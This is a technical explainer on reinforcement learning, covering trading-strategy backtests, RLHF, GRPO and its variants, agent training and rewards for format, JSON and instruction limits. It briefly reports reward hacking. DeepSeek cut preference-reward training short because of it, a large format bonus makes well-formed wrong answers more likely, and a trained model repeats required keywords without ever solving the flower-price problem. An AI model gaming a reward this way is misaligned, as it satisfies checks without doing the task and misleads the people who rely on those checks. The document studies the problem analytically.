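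*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) presents a way to correct a single reported Sharpe ratio. The deflated ratio is the probability that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds the highest one expected from luck alone, given the number of versions tried. It also allows for returns that don't follow a normal distribution, such as those of a strategy with many small gains and a few huge losses.

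Suppose a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 3.0 after one year of normally distributed daily returns. If it was the only strategy tried, its ratio is three standard errors above zero, and the probability that the true ratio is above zero comes out at 99.9%. If it was the best of 100 strategies whose ratios varied as much as luck alone would produce, the benchmark rises from zero to 2.5. The ratio is then only about half a standard error above the benchmark, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is about 68%. The calculation requires an accurate count of the versions tried, which published backtests almost never include.

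In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022) applied the overfitting estimate to reinforcement learning. They trained agents to trade ten cryptocurrencies on data from February to April 2022, trying 50 combinations of training settings for each method. They rejected any agent whose estimated probability of overfitting was 10% or more. The test covered the next 58 days, when the market crashed twice. TD3 and SAC in the table are two other methods that train an actor and a critic. The three PPO agents differ in how the researchers divided the training data to choose the settings.

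| | Probability of overfitting | Return in the test |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ten divisions of the data | 8.0% | −35.0% |
| PPO, five divisions | 7.9% | −55.5% |
| TD3 | 9.6% | −59.1% |
| PPO, one division | 17.5% | −49.4% |
| SAC | 21.3% | −59.5% |
| Equal amounts of each currency | | −47.8% |
| Market index | | −50.8% |

The table gives little support for Gort and colleagues' conclusion that less overfitted agents earned higher returns. The agent with the lowest probability of overfitting lost more than one that failed the overfitting test, and TD3, which passed, lost almost as much as SAC, which failed. Every agent lost at least a third of its money. A low probability of overfitting means that the ranking of an agent's versions is stable, which can be true even if they all lose money.

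The best agent lost less than the market, but this may be partly due to a rule that Gort and colleagues added by hand. The agents sold everything when an index of cryptocurrency volatility rose above about 90. The researchers set this cut-off to the index's average level during the two crashes in the test period, a figure no trader could have known beforehand.

### Attempts to repeat the results

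In a master's thesis at Linköping University, Rantil and Dahlén tried to reproduce the savings in trade execution that Nevmyvaka and colleagues reported in 2006, but matched them in only a few cases. Another reinforcement learning method with a modified reward did better, though simple strategies still beat it in many settings. PPO beat all the other methods in the one setting where they tried it. The thesis was not an exact replication because its data, from the asset manager Lynx, showed the order book only once a minute, whereas the 2006 study had detailed records of orders. The coarser data may explain some of the difference in results.

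Jiang and colleagues' portfolio method also performed worse when others tried it on shares. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan, 2025) reviews 167 articles, but its performance comparisons use synthetic data, so they are not evidence about real markets.

### A game with a known best policy

In a real market nobody knows the best policy, so a learned one could fall far short of it without anyone noticing. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (Wong and Campajola, 2026) avoids this problem by using a simulated game whose best policy mathematicians had already worked out. A broker takes orders from an informed trader, who has a private signal about the price, and from uninformed clients, whose orders vary at random. The broker then trades on the open market to offset the resulting position, weighing the cost of trading quickly against the risk of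 waiting. The solution gives the best trading speed at every moment as a weighted sum of five quantities, including the broker's position and the informed trader's signal.

Wong and Campajola trained PPO to play the broker in five separate runs of four million steps each. It came close to the best policy when there were no uninformed clients, but when they were included, its average payoff was −7.06, compared with 0.13 for the best policy. A version whose network could carry information from earlier steps did even worse, at −39.19.

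The reward was correct, since Wong and Campajola derived it from the broker's payoff and checked it numerically. The network also seems to have been large enough, because an identical one trained by supervised learning copied the best actions well, although they ran this check only without the uninformed clients. The critic is a more likely cause of the problem. Its predictions separated good situations from bad ones, but across 120 pairs of nearby actions they ranked the better action higher only 51.7% of the time, about what chance would give. Such errors give PPO little guidance on small improvements.

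Training was also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 does not change which policy is best, but it lowered the payoff in all five runs, by 29 on average.

Finally, Wong and Campajola halved the cost of trading, kept the old solution as a starting point, and used PPO to learn a correction to it. All five corrections improved the payoff, but on average they closed only 2.22% of the gap to the new best policy. Other training settings might do better. Still, a real market is harder than this game and comes with no solution to start from or compare against.

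### Why execution is an easier case

Testing a policy that predicts returns takes a long time. If its true annual Sharpe ratio is 0.5, it needs 16 years for the expected result to be two standard errors above zero, and the market may change in the meantime. An execution policy can be tested faster because it can handle thousands of orders in a much shorter time. Suppose it saves an average of 1 basis point per order, with a standard deviation of 30 basis points. After 10,000 independent orders, the standard error is 0.3 basis points, so the expected saving is more than three standard errors above zero. In practice, a broker would need more orders than this, because orders placed at the same time share the same market movements and so aren't independent.

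CFA Institute's *Using AI to Develop Optimal Trade Execution Strategies* (2026) describes a University of Exeter student project that compared a learned execution policy with an even trading schedule on identical simulated price paths. The learned policy did better in about two-thirds of the simulations, by around 20 basis points on average. The students called this advantage small and noisy, and warned that their simulation left out fees and delays. But because both methods were tested on the same prices, a general rise or fall in the market could not by itself explain the difference.

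The task also depends less on forecasting. A trader pays the spread on every market order, and a policy can save part of it by waiting at the right moments, without predicting next month's price. Profits from forecasts tend to shrink as other traders find the same pattern. Simulators still can't fully capture how other traders react, so live trading is a more important check than simulation.

### Policies in live use

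RBC launched Aiden in 2020 with its VWAP algorithm. According to the business news site Verdict, the bank added a second algorithm, Aiden Arrival, in 2022 and increased the number of inputs from 200 to 300. Arrival compares its prices with the market price when the order begins, which makes its results noisier because any later movement of the whole market counts for or against it. Risk.net, a financial news service, reported in *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos* that the bank planned to extend the technology from shares to currencies and interest rate products.

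RBC has used Aiden for several years, which suggests that the bank finds it worth keeping but doesn't show how much money it saves. The claims of better results come mainly from RBC, without a published comparison against other brokers' algorithms on similar orders.

In 2019, JP Morgan launched a deep neural network for executing currency trades, which the bank said would replicate reinforcement learning. Risk.net reported in *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* that the bank later withdrew the model. It turned to simpler models that are easier to explain to clients. The bank cited the original model's complexity and problems with interpreting data, but those reasons don't show whether the model was saving clients money.

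## How does reinforcement learning train a language model to reason?

A trading policy gets its reward from market prices, but developers have to construct a reward for a language model's answers. They first based it on which answers people preferred. Since late 2024 they have also used programs that check whether an answer is correct, and they have used this kind of reward to train models to reason at length before answering. Both approaches use policy gradients, adapted to long texts that earn a single reward at the end.

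### Rewards from people's preferences

OpenAI made reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, well known with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained it from GPT-3, which could continue a text plausibly but often failed to follow instructions. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them through supervised learning. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine answers from best to worst, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. OpenAI then used PPO to train GPT-3 further, so that it wrote answers the reward model scored highly.

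The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). If a contractor preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, training reduces

−ln σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The σ term is the predicted probability that a person prefers y₁. A lead of one point corresponds to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Rankings are an efficient way to collect this data, because a single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

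The scores are only rough. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the preferences of contractors whose rankings they had not trained on. A policy that pursues such a score without restraint can end up writing texts that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty, so that PPO maximized

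r(x, y) − β ln [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

π is the policy in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The logarithm for an answer is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. If the policy has made each of 200 tokens 5% more probable, the logarithm is about 9.8, and with β = 0.02 the penalty is about 0.2 points.

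The policy that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) e^(r/β). If two answers were equally probable at the start and one scores a point higher, then with β = 1 the higher-scoring answer gets 73% of their combined probability, the same as the share of people expected to prefer it. With β = 0.1, it gets more than 99.99%, so a weak penalty turns a mild preference into near certainty. PPO's clipping does not prevent this, because it limits only how far the policy can move on one batch of samples, and many small updates can add up to a large change. The KL penalty limits the total distance from the starting point.

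The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the model trained only by imitation 73% of the time, and the largest version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from a given text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%, though the imitation stage may account for part of the improvement. InstructGPT got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, but mixing ordinary text prediction into the PPO updates recovered most of the loss.

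Human preferences are less useful for training a model on difficult reasoning, because a person who can't solve a problem may well prefer a fluent wrong solution to a clumsy correct one.

### Rewards from a checker

If a problem has a known answer, a program can check the model's answer against it, so training needs no reward model. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before its answer, but the company published few details of the method. Two months later the Allen Institute for AI released its Tülu 3 models and named training with automatically checked answers "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". In January 2025 two Chinese companies described how they had trained models to reason. Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025) covers a model that matched o1 on several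 tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), was later published in revised form in *Nature*.

For mathematics, the model has to put its final answer in a specified place, such as inside a box. The checker extracts this answer, compares it with the reference, and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Comparing characters would reject 0.5 when the reference is 1/2, so developers use algebra software that tests whether two expressions are equal. The checker doesn't evaluate the reasoning, so a solution with two errors that cancel out earns full reward. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically.

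The choice of questions matters as much as the checker. A guess on a four-option multiple-choice question earns the reward a quarter of the time, so Microsoft AI rewrote most such questions to require a full answer for *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). It also checked the reference answers for mistakes. When its strongest solver rarely matched the reference, it showed a judge model both the reference and the solver's most common answer, without revealing which was which. If the judge chose the solver's answer, Microsoft AI dropped the question.

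For programming, the checker runs the model's code on tests. Passing them shows that the code is correct only if the tests are thorough. Some programming competitions don't publish their tests, so Guo and colleagues had an older model write new ones. They discarded any test that known correct programs failed, then selected from the rest tests that known faulty programs failed.

A checker also reduces the computing resources needed for training. Lambert counts four networks in RLHF with PPO: the policy, the reward model, the frozen copy for the KL penalty, and the critic. A checker replaces the reward model, and GRPO removes the critic.

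### GRPO step by step

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, in 2024. For each question, the current policy writes a group of G answers, and the checker gives each one a reward rᵢ. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then maximizes

(1/G) Σᵢ [ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β Dᵢ ]

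The first term is the PPO objective, where ρᵢ is the probability ratio for the whole answer. The second term is a KL penalty. Dᵢ equals q − ln q − 1, where q is the answer's probability under the frozen model divided by its probability under the current policy. Dᵢ is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers it for every token in the other six. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be +2.65 and the wrong answers would get −0.38 each.

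If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from such a group, although generating it takes as much computation as any other. This happens in about 10% of groups of eight when the model gets the question right a quarter of the time, and in 92% when it gets the question right 1% of the time. Groups of 128 would reduce the 92% to 28%, but would take 16 times as much computation.

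Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight each question gets. For the one-parameter policy used earlier to illustrate REINFORCE, the expected gradient was p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a right answer. In a large group, the division changes this to √(p(1 − p)). A question at p = 0.5 then gets about five times the weight of one at p = 0.01, instead of about 25 times.

With one update per batch and no KL penalty, every ρᵢ is 1, clipping has no effect, and GRPO's gradient is the average of Aᵢ ∇ ln π. Apart from the division by the standard deviation, this is REINFORCE with the group's mean reward as the baseline. A baseline is not supposed to depend on the sampled action, but including the answer's own reward in the mean only makes the gradient slightly smaller on average, without changing its direction. In a group of eight, the difference between a reward and the group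 mean is exactly 7/8 of the difference between that reward and the mean of the other seven.

DeepSeek's own training generated 8,192 answers at a time, 16 for each of 512 questions, and split them into 16 portions with one update on each. By the later updates the policy had changed, so the ratios were no longer 1. In one stage the developers set ε to 10, compared with 0.2 in the original PPO experiments. This allowed an answer's probability to grow elevenfold and put no limit on how far it could fall. They found that a low ε removed the gradient from too many tokens, while a high one risked instability. The KL penalty was also weak, with β = 0.001, and they replaced the frozen model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy, unlike InstructGPT's, could move a long way from where it began.

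The critic is hard to train for this kind of task because it must predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right, and the model may still correct an early mistake. Guo and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems. PPO did much worse when its setting λ was 0.95, a common default. At this value, the final reward's direct influence shrinks by 5% for each token further back, so less than 1% remains after 100 tokens, and the advantages of early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic. With λ = 1, the final reward counts in full for every token, and PPO nearly matched GRPO. The critic was also the most likely reason that PPO fell short in Wong and Campajola's simulated brokerage game.

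### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. It prompted the model to give its reasoning and then an answer. The model received a point for a correct answer and a format reward of equal weight for marking off its reasoning.

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. R1-Zero's average score on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 to about 23 of the 30 problems. Taking the most common answer from several tries raised it to 86.7%. On another set of competition problems, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while the easier levels reached 90% or more early in training.

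The solutions also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The reward did not explicitly favor either change. Solutions in which the model rechecked its work were presumably right more often, so the updates made rechecking more likely. When the developers doubled the maximum length to about 65,000 tokens late in the training, both length and accuracy jumped.

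R1-Zero did have worked examples indirectly, because its base model had learned from a large amount of mathematical text and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues also acknowledged that paraphrased versions of older test problems might have remained in the data. But memorized problems can't explain the whole result, because R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the cutoff date of the base model's training data. That score doesn't show whether reinforcement learning gave the model a new ability or made an existing one more dependable.

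R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages:

1. The base model learned to imitate a few thousand solutions in a conversational style. The developers made these by having people and another model rewrite R1-Zero's correct solutions.
2. Reinforcement learning with checkers followed, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
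3. The developers sampled many solutions from the result and kept the correct ones. They trained the base model on about 600,000 of these and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning combined checkers with reward models for helpfulness and safety. The preference rewards came in only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

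| Score (%) | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Following format instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Wins in judged comparisons (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

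The finished model followed instructions far better than R1-Zero and did much better in comparisons judged by another model. But it scored lower on the olympiad and science questions, and its readable style may have lowered those scores. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered programming scores. In stage 2, reinforcement learning with checkers improved mathematics and programming the most. Stage 4 mostly improved scores that depend on preferences and instructions.

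Renting the computing time for all this would have cost about $294,000, including $202,000 for R1-Zero. These figures exclude the base model, which cost far more.

### Repairs to GRPO

R1 prompted many attempts to improve GRPO, most of which concern how the objective treats individual tokens. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of thousands of token ratios, so it can become extremely large or small. Implementations therefore usually calculate and clip a separate ratio for each token, but give every token in an answer the same advantage.

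Clipping each token this way limits how much a rare token's probability can rise. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before its gradient vanishes, while one at 60% can rise to 72%. A rare token that started a successful line of reasoning therefore becomes only slightly more likely, and the policy's choices become less varied. DAPO, a 2025 method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper limit and keeps the lower one unchanged. It also discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more questions until the batch is full.

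The original GRPO also penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one, because it averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the answers. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a push of −0.0058 in a 100-token answer but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token answer. This encourages the model to write longer answers when it is wrong. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the batch, so every token counts equally. Dr. GRPO, another 2025 method, divides by a fixed constant instead of the answer's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, so questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong no longer receive extra weight.

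GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses one ratio for the whole answer again, but takes the geometric mean of the token ratios to keep it stable. If an answer's three tokens have ratios of 0.5, 1.1 and 2.0, their product is 1.1 and their geometric mean is about 1.03. GSPO then clips or keeps the answer as a unit, using a much narrower range than PPO's. This helps with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. In these models, a small update can change which parts handle a token and make its probability jump, even though the answer as a whole has hardly changed.

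CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, keeps the gradient for tokens that would lose it under ordinary clipping. Words such as "however" and "wait" are rare at first, so their ratios quickly pass the limit and ordinary clipping drops them from later updates on the same batch. CISPO caps the ratio but uses it only as a fixed weight on the REINFORCE gradient. With an advantage of 1.73, a ratio of 1.5 and a limit of 1.2, ordinary clipping gives the token no gradient, while CISPO gives it a weight of 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08.

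### Keeping a long run stable

Developers in 2026 combine these ideas. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 with GRPO, token-level averaging and separate upper and lower limits, but kept the division by the standard deviation. The objective it reports has no KL penalty. Like R1-Zero, the model started reinforcement learning without having seen examples of the kind of reasoning it was to produce.

The system first samples 16 answers to each question. If 5% to 80% of them are correct, it continues sampling until it has 128. It trains on those answers only if 10% to 80% of the 128 are correct, which excludes both very hard and easy questions.

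The clipping range starts at 0.4 to 2.5, and its upper limit can rise to 5. An automatic controller adjusts this limit based on the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its token choices are. The controller raises the limit when entropy falls below a target, which lets rare tokens gain probability faster, and lowers it when entropy is above the target.

By design, PPO does not clip corrections when a probability has moved in the wrong direction. In long runs, these corrections were occasionally large enough to destabilize training, so the developers capped every ratio of new to old probability at 50.

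Some runs still collapsed because the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model computed slightly different probabilities, and the discrepancies built up. Restarting from an earlier copy of the model often failed because the fault was already in its parameters many steps before the collapse. The developers instead collected about a million correct solutions from the run, trained a fresh model to imitate them, and resumed reinforcement learning from there. They used the same procedure to carry progress over to newer base models.

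Microsoft AI trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for programming and tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It merged them by training a single model on their outputs, then gave that model a short final round of reinforcement learning. The final model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME.

### Long tasks with tools

Reinforcement learning now also trains agents that work through long tasks. The model writes a command, such as one to run a program or edit a file, and the system carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then uses the result to choose its next step. This continues until the model stops or reaches a limit, and then a checker examines the outcome. In the terms used for trading, the state here depends on an environment outside the model, and the reward may come after hundreds of actions.

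Building enough environments is a large part of the work. Microsoft AI started with 102 million proposed changes to public software projects and found 4.87 million that came with tests and a linked description of a problem. For each one, an agent tried to reconstruct a working copy of the project. The developers then ran the project's tests before and after the human programmer's fix. Tests that passed only after the fix show whether the model has solved the problem, and tests that passed both times show whether it has broken something else. About one in 18 problems, or 265,617, passed all the checks. Many of the rest had vague descriptions or unsuitable tests, and the developers used some of those projects to create artificial problems.

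Microsoft AI assigns the same advantage to every token the model writes during a task. When an attempt fails, training therefore lowers the probability of its sensible steps along with its mistakes, as in REINFORCE, but over a much longer sequence. Training on mathematics alongside the tool tasks made the runs more stable and improved performance on the tool tasks. The tool tasks did not affect performance on mathematics.

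Moonshot AI has extended this kind of training over several models. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in real and artificial environments, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) adds images and teams of agents that divide up a task. *Kimi K3* (July 2026) covers general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort, and these tasks can run to a million tokens.

According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot trained nine complete specialist models, one for each combination of three kinds of task and three levels of effort, and then merged them into one. During merging, the final model generates its own attempts, and each token earns a reward based on its probability under the relevant specialist compared with its probability under the final model. This gives feedback on every token, which a checker at the end of a task can't provide.

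The engineering is difficult because some tasks take much longer than others. Once enough attempts have finished, Moonshot's system pauses the rest and resumes them in the next round. A single attempt can therefore contain tokens from several versions of the policy, so the training includes an extra term to compensate. Each attempt runs in its own virtual computer, which can spend about 98% of its time waiting for the model. Moonshot created more than 51 million of these computers for training and testing, and made them quick to pause so that idle ones would not use up memory.

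Other companies train Moonshot's models further. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes how Cursor trained the model further on code, then used reinforcement learning in a close imitation of the Cursor product. Better results from the code training led to better results from reinforcement learning.

In September 2026, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* reported the effect of more reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, which had already been trained extensively with it. Cognition trained all effort levels in one run by subtracting a penalty from the reward, instead of training separate models and merging them.

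| Score on programming tasks | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% |

FrontierCode, Cognition's own test, has only 100 tasks, so the gain there is about six tasks. The gains on the other three tests are similar, so luck is an unlikely explanation. They also suggest that Moonshot had left room for this kind of training to improve its model. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents kept their lead over their base models even when both had many tries.

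The gains can carry over to tasks unlike those in training, though not always enough to match a larger model. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that the companies Cognition and Applied Compute trained to find bugs. It compares the model with Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4.6 using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed bugs and false alarms. Reinforcement learning closed a gap of 0.09 on tasks similar to the training data and narrowed a gap of 0.49 to 0.29 on unfamiliar ones.

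## How can a reward keep the output within set limits?

Checking whether an answer keeps to a limit is often easier than checking whether it is true, because a program can count words or look for a required phrase without any knowledge of the subject. Developers therefore combine the reward for correctness with rewards for form, length and following instructions. They must weight these rewards carefully, because a model can usually learn to pass a simple check long before it learns to solve the problem.

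### A bonus for form

*DeepSeek-R1* gave a format reward to answers that put the reasoning between a pair of tags, so that software could separate it from the final answer. It also gave a reward for keeping to one language, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language.

The weight of such a bonus determines what the model learns. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for good formatting. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question, one of each kind in the table. The table shows each answer's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets, for that bonus and two larger ones.

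| Answer | Bonus of 0.1 | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well formed | 1.1 (+1.09) | 2 (+1.41) | 3 (+1.34) |
| Right, badly formed | 1.0 (+0.90) | 1 (0) | 1 (−0.45) |
| Wrong, well formed | 0.1 (−0.90) | 1 (0) | 2 (+0.45) |
| Wrong, badly formed | 0 (−1.09) | 0 (−1.41) | 0 (−1.34) |

With a format bonus of 0.1, the reward depends almost entirely on correctness. With a bonus of 1, the weighting DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, a well-formed wrong answer earns the same reward as a badly formed right one. With a bonus of 2, training makes the well-formed wrong answer more likely and the badly formed right one less likely.

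Even a small bonus can have a large effect on hard questions. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and two are well formed, those two get a reward of 0.1 and the rest get 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the two well-formed answers get an advantage of +1.73, the same as two correct answers would get in a group without the bonus. Without the division, their advantage would be only +0.075.

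This effect disappears once every answer has the right format, because subtracting the group's mean then cancels the bonus. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, cites a project in which the format reward quickly reached its maximum, within about 60 steps. According to the survey, no rigorous experiment had shown that format rewards help.

R1 learned its own output format, but DeepSeek acknowledged that it was still worse than existing models at structured output in general. Learning one format evidently did not teach it to follow others.

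### Data that other software can read

Programs that use a language model's output often need it in JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. A single missing bracket can make the whole output unreadable to the program. A schema specifies which fields the output must have and which values they may take.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, collected about 40,000 schemas, many long and deeply nested. Rewarding only fully valid output gives little guidance on these, because a single mistake reduces the reward to zero. Their checker therefore gave partial credit for the share of correct tokens, and they combined this with the score of a learned reward model. They also had the model write comments about the structure as it filled in the fields, and the checker ignored these comments.

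After training with PPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced valid output for 79.7% of the test schemas, up from 36.5%. Supervised training on examples reached 60.6%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 61.1%. In a short experiment on a smaller model, an all-or-nothing reward raised the score from 28.5% to 31.2%. Adding partial credit brought it to 35.6%, and adding the comments that plan the structure helped more, bringing it to 44.9%.

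Putting the output in a valid format did not improve its content. When the 8-billion-parameter model had to answer school mathematics problems in JSON, its accuracy fell from 95.9% to 90.9%. Results were mixed for tool calls, in which a model writes JSON to tell another program what to do. On the larger model, reinforcement learning scored 70.1%, compared with 52.7% for supervised training, but on the smaller one it scored 57.0%, compared with 64.1%.

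A reward for JSON has to cover each property the developer wants. *RL-Struct* (2025) combines several rewards, and its model learned syntax first and content later. Removing the reward for valid syntax caused a sharp rise in syntax errors, and removing the reward for structure led to missing fields. *Think Inside the JSON* (2025) rewards output for matching the fields of a reference object and for being similar in length. Length is a weak check because an object full of wrong values can still be the right length.

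Simple schemas are no longer a useful test. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model already followed them 88% to 96% of the time before reinforcement learning and nearly always afterward, so the paper uses a harder set of schemas.

### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding controls the form of the output without training. At each step, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Outlines and XGrammar are widely used tools for this.

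Suppose a form requires a number for a person's age, but the source text doesn't give one, and the model assigns a probability of 90% to "unknown", 4% to "34" and 6% to other numbers. Constrained decoding blocks "unknown", so the probability of "34" rises to 40%. The model will output a valid number, but it will be a guess. A better schema would allow the field to be empty.

Constrained decoding can guarantee valid syntax if the tool supports every rule in the schema and the output finishes within the length limit. It can't guarantee correct content, and Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which it lowered answer quality, particularly with complex schemas. Reinforcement learning changes the model's probabilities, so it can make both valid syntax and correct content more likely, but it guarantees neither. The model that Lu and colleagues trained still produced invalid output about one time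 in five. Developers can use both methods, with training to improve the content and constrained decoding to prevent the remaining syntax errors.

### Instructions a program can check

Users also set limits in ordinary language, such as "use at most 100 words" or "don't use commas". IFEval, published in 2023, was for several years the standard test of whether models follow such instructions. It has about 540 prompts and 25 kinds of instruction, all of which a short program can check. By 2025 some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%.

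Models that scored high on IFEval could still fail to follow unfamiliar instructions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a test with 58 new kinds of instruction, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

Pyatkin and colleagues then used GRPO to train models on 29 other new kinds of instruction and those from IFEval. They attached several instructions to each prompt and rewarded each answer with a weighted sum of the checks it passed. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The larger gain on IFBench is more informative because the training included none of its instructions.

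Variety in the training data helped. Models did better when they trained on up to five or six instructions at once, even though the test prompts had no more than three. For numerical limits, training on a wide range that included the test values worked at least as well as training on the test range alone. Training on a different range worked less well. For example, training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences prepared models poorly for limits of 1 to 20.

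The same checks can also be used with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers instead of using reinforcement learning on fresh samples. With the same starting model and prompts, GRPO scored 89.7% on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7%. On IFBench, GRPO led by only 30.6% to 29.3%, so its advantage was mostly on familiar kinds of instruction.

The training also taught the model to neglect the task. One prompt contained a problem about the price of flowers and required certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The trained model repeated the highlighted keywords over and over and never solved the problem. Its score on AlpacaEval, which compares the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%.

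As a remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model that scores the whole answer. If V is the reward from the checks and S the reward model's score, the final reward is

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
- V if V is 0 or less.

For a single instruction worth one point, a good answer that obeys it gets 2, a poor answer that obeys it gets 0.5, and any answer that disobeys it gets 0. A string of keywords that stays within the limit can therefore score higher than a thoughtful answer that breaks it.

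With this reward, AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6%, but IFEval was 86.1% and IFBench was 30%. The reward restored most of the lost quality but erased more than three-quarters of the gain on unfamiliar instructions.

### Length and effort

Reasoning models can spend thousands of tokens on a problem, so developers also want to control how long they reason. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added a target length between 100 and 4,000 tokens to each mathematics problem and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the reward

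r = c − α |n* − n|

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, n* is the target, n is the actual length and α is 0.0003. With a target of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens earns 0.7 and a wrong answer of exactly 2,000 earns 0. A correct answer would have to miss the target by more than 3,333 tokens to score below a wrong one that hit it. Raising α would make length matter more.

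For users who want a maximum instead of an exact length, they trained the model further with

r = c × clip(α(n* − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

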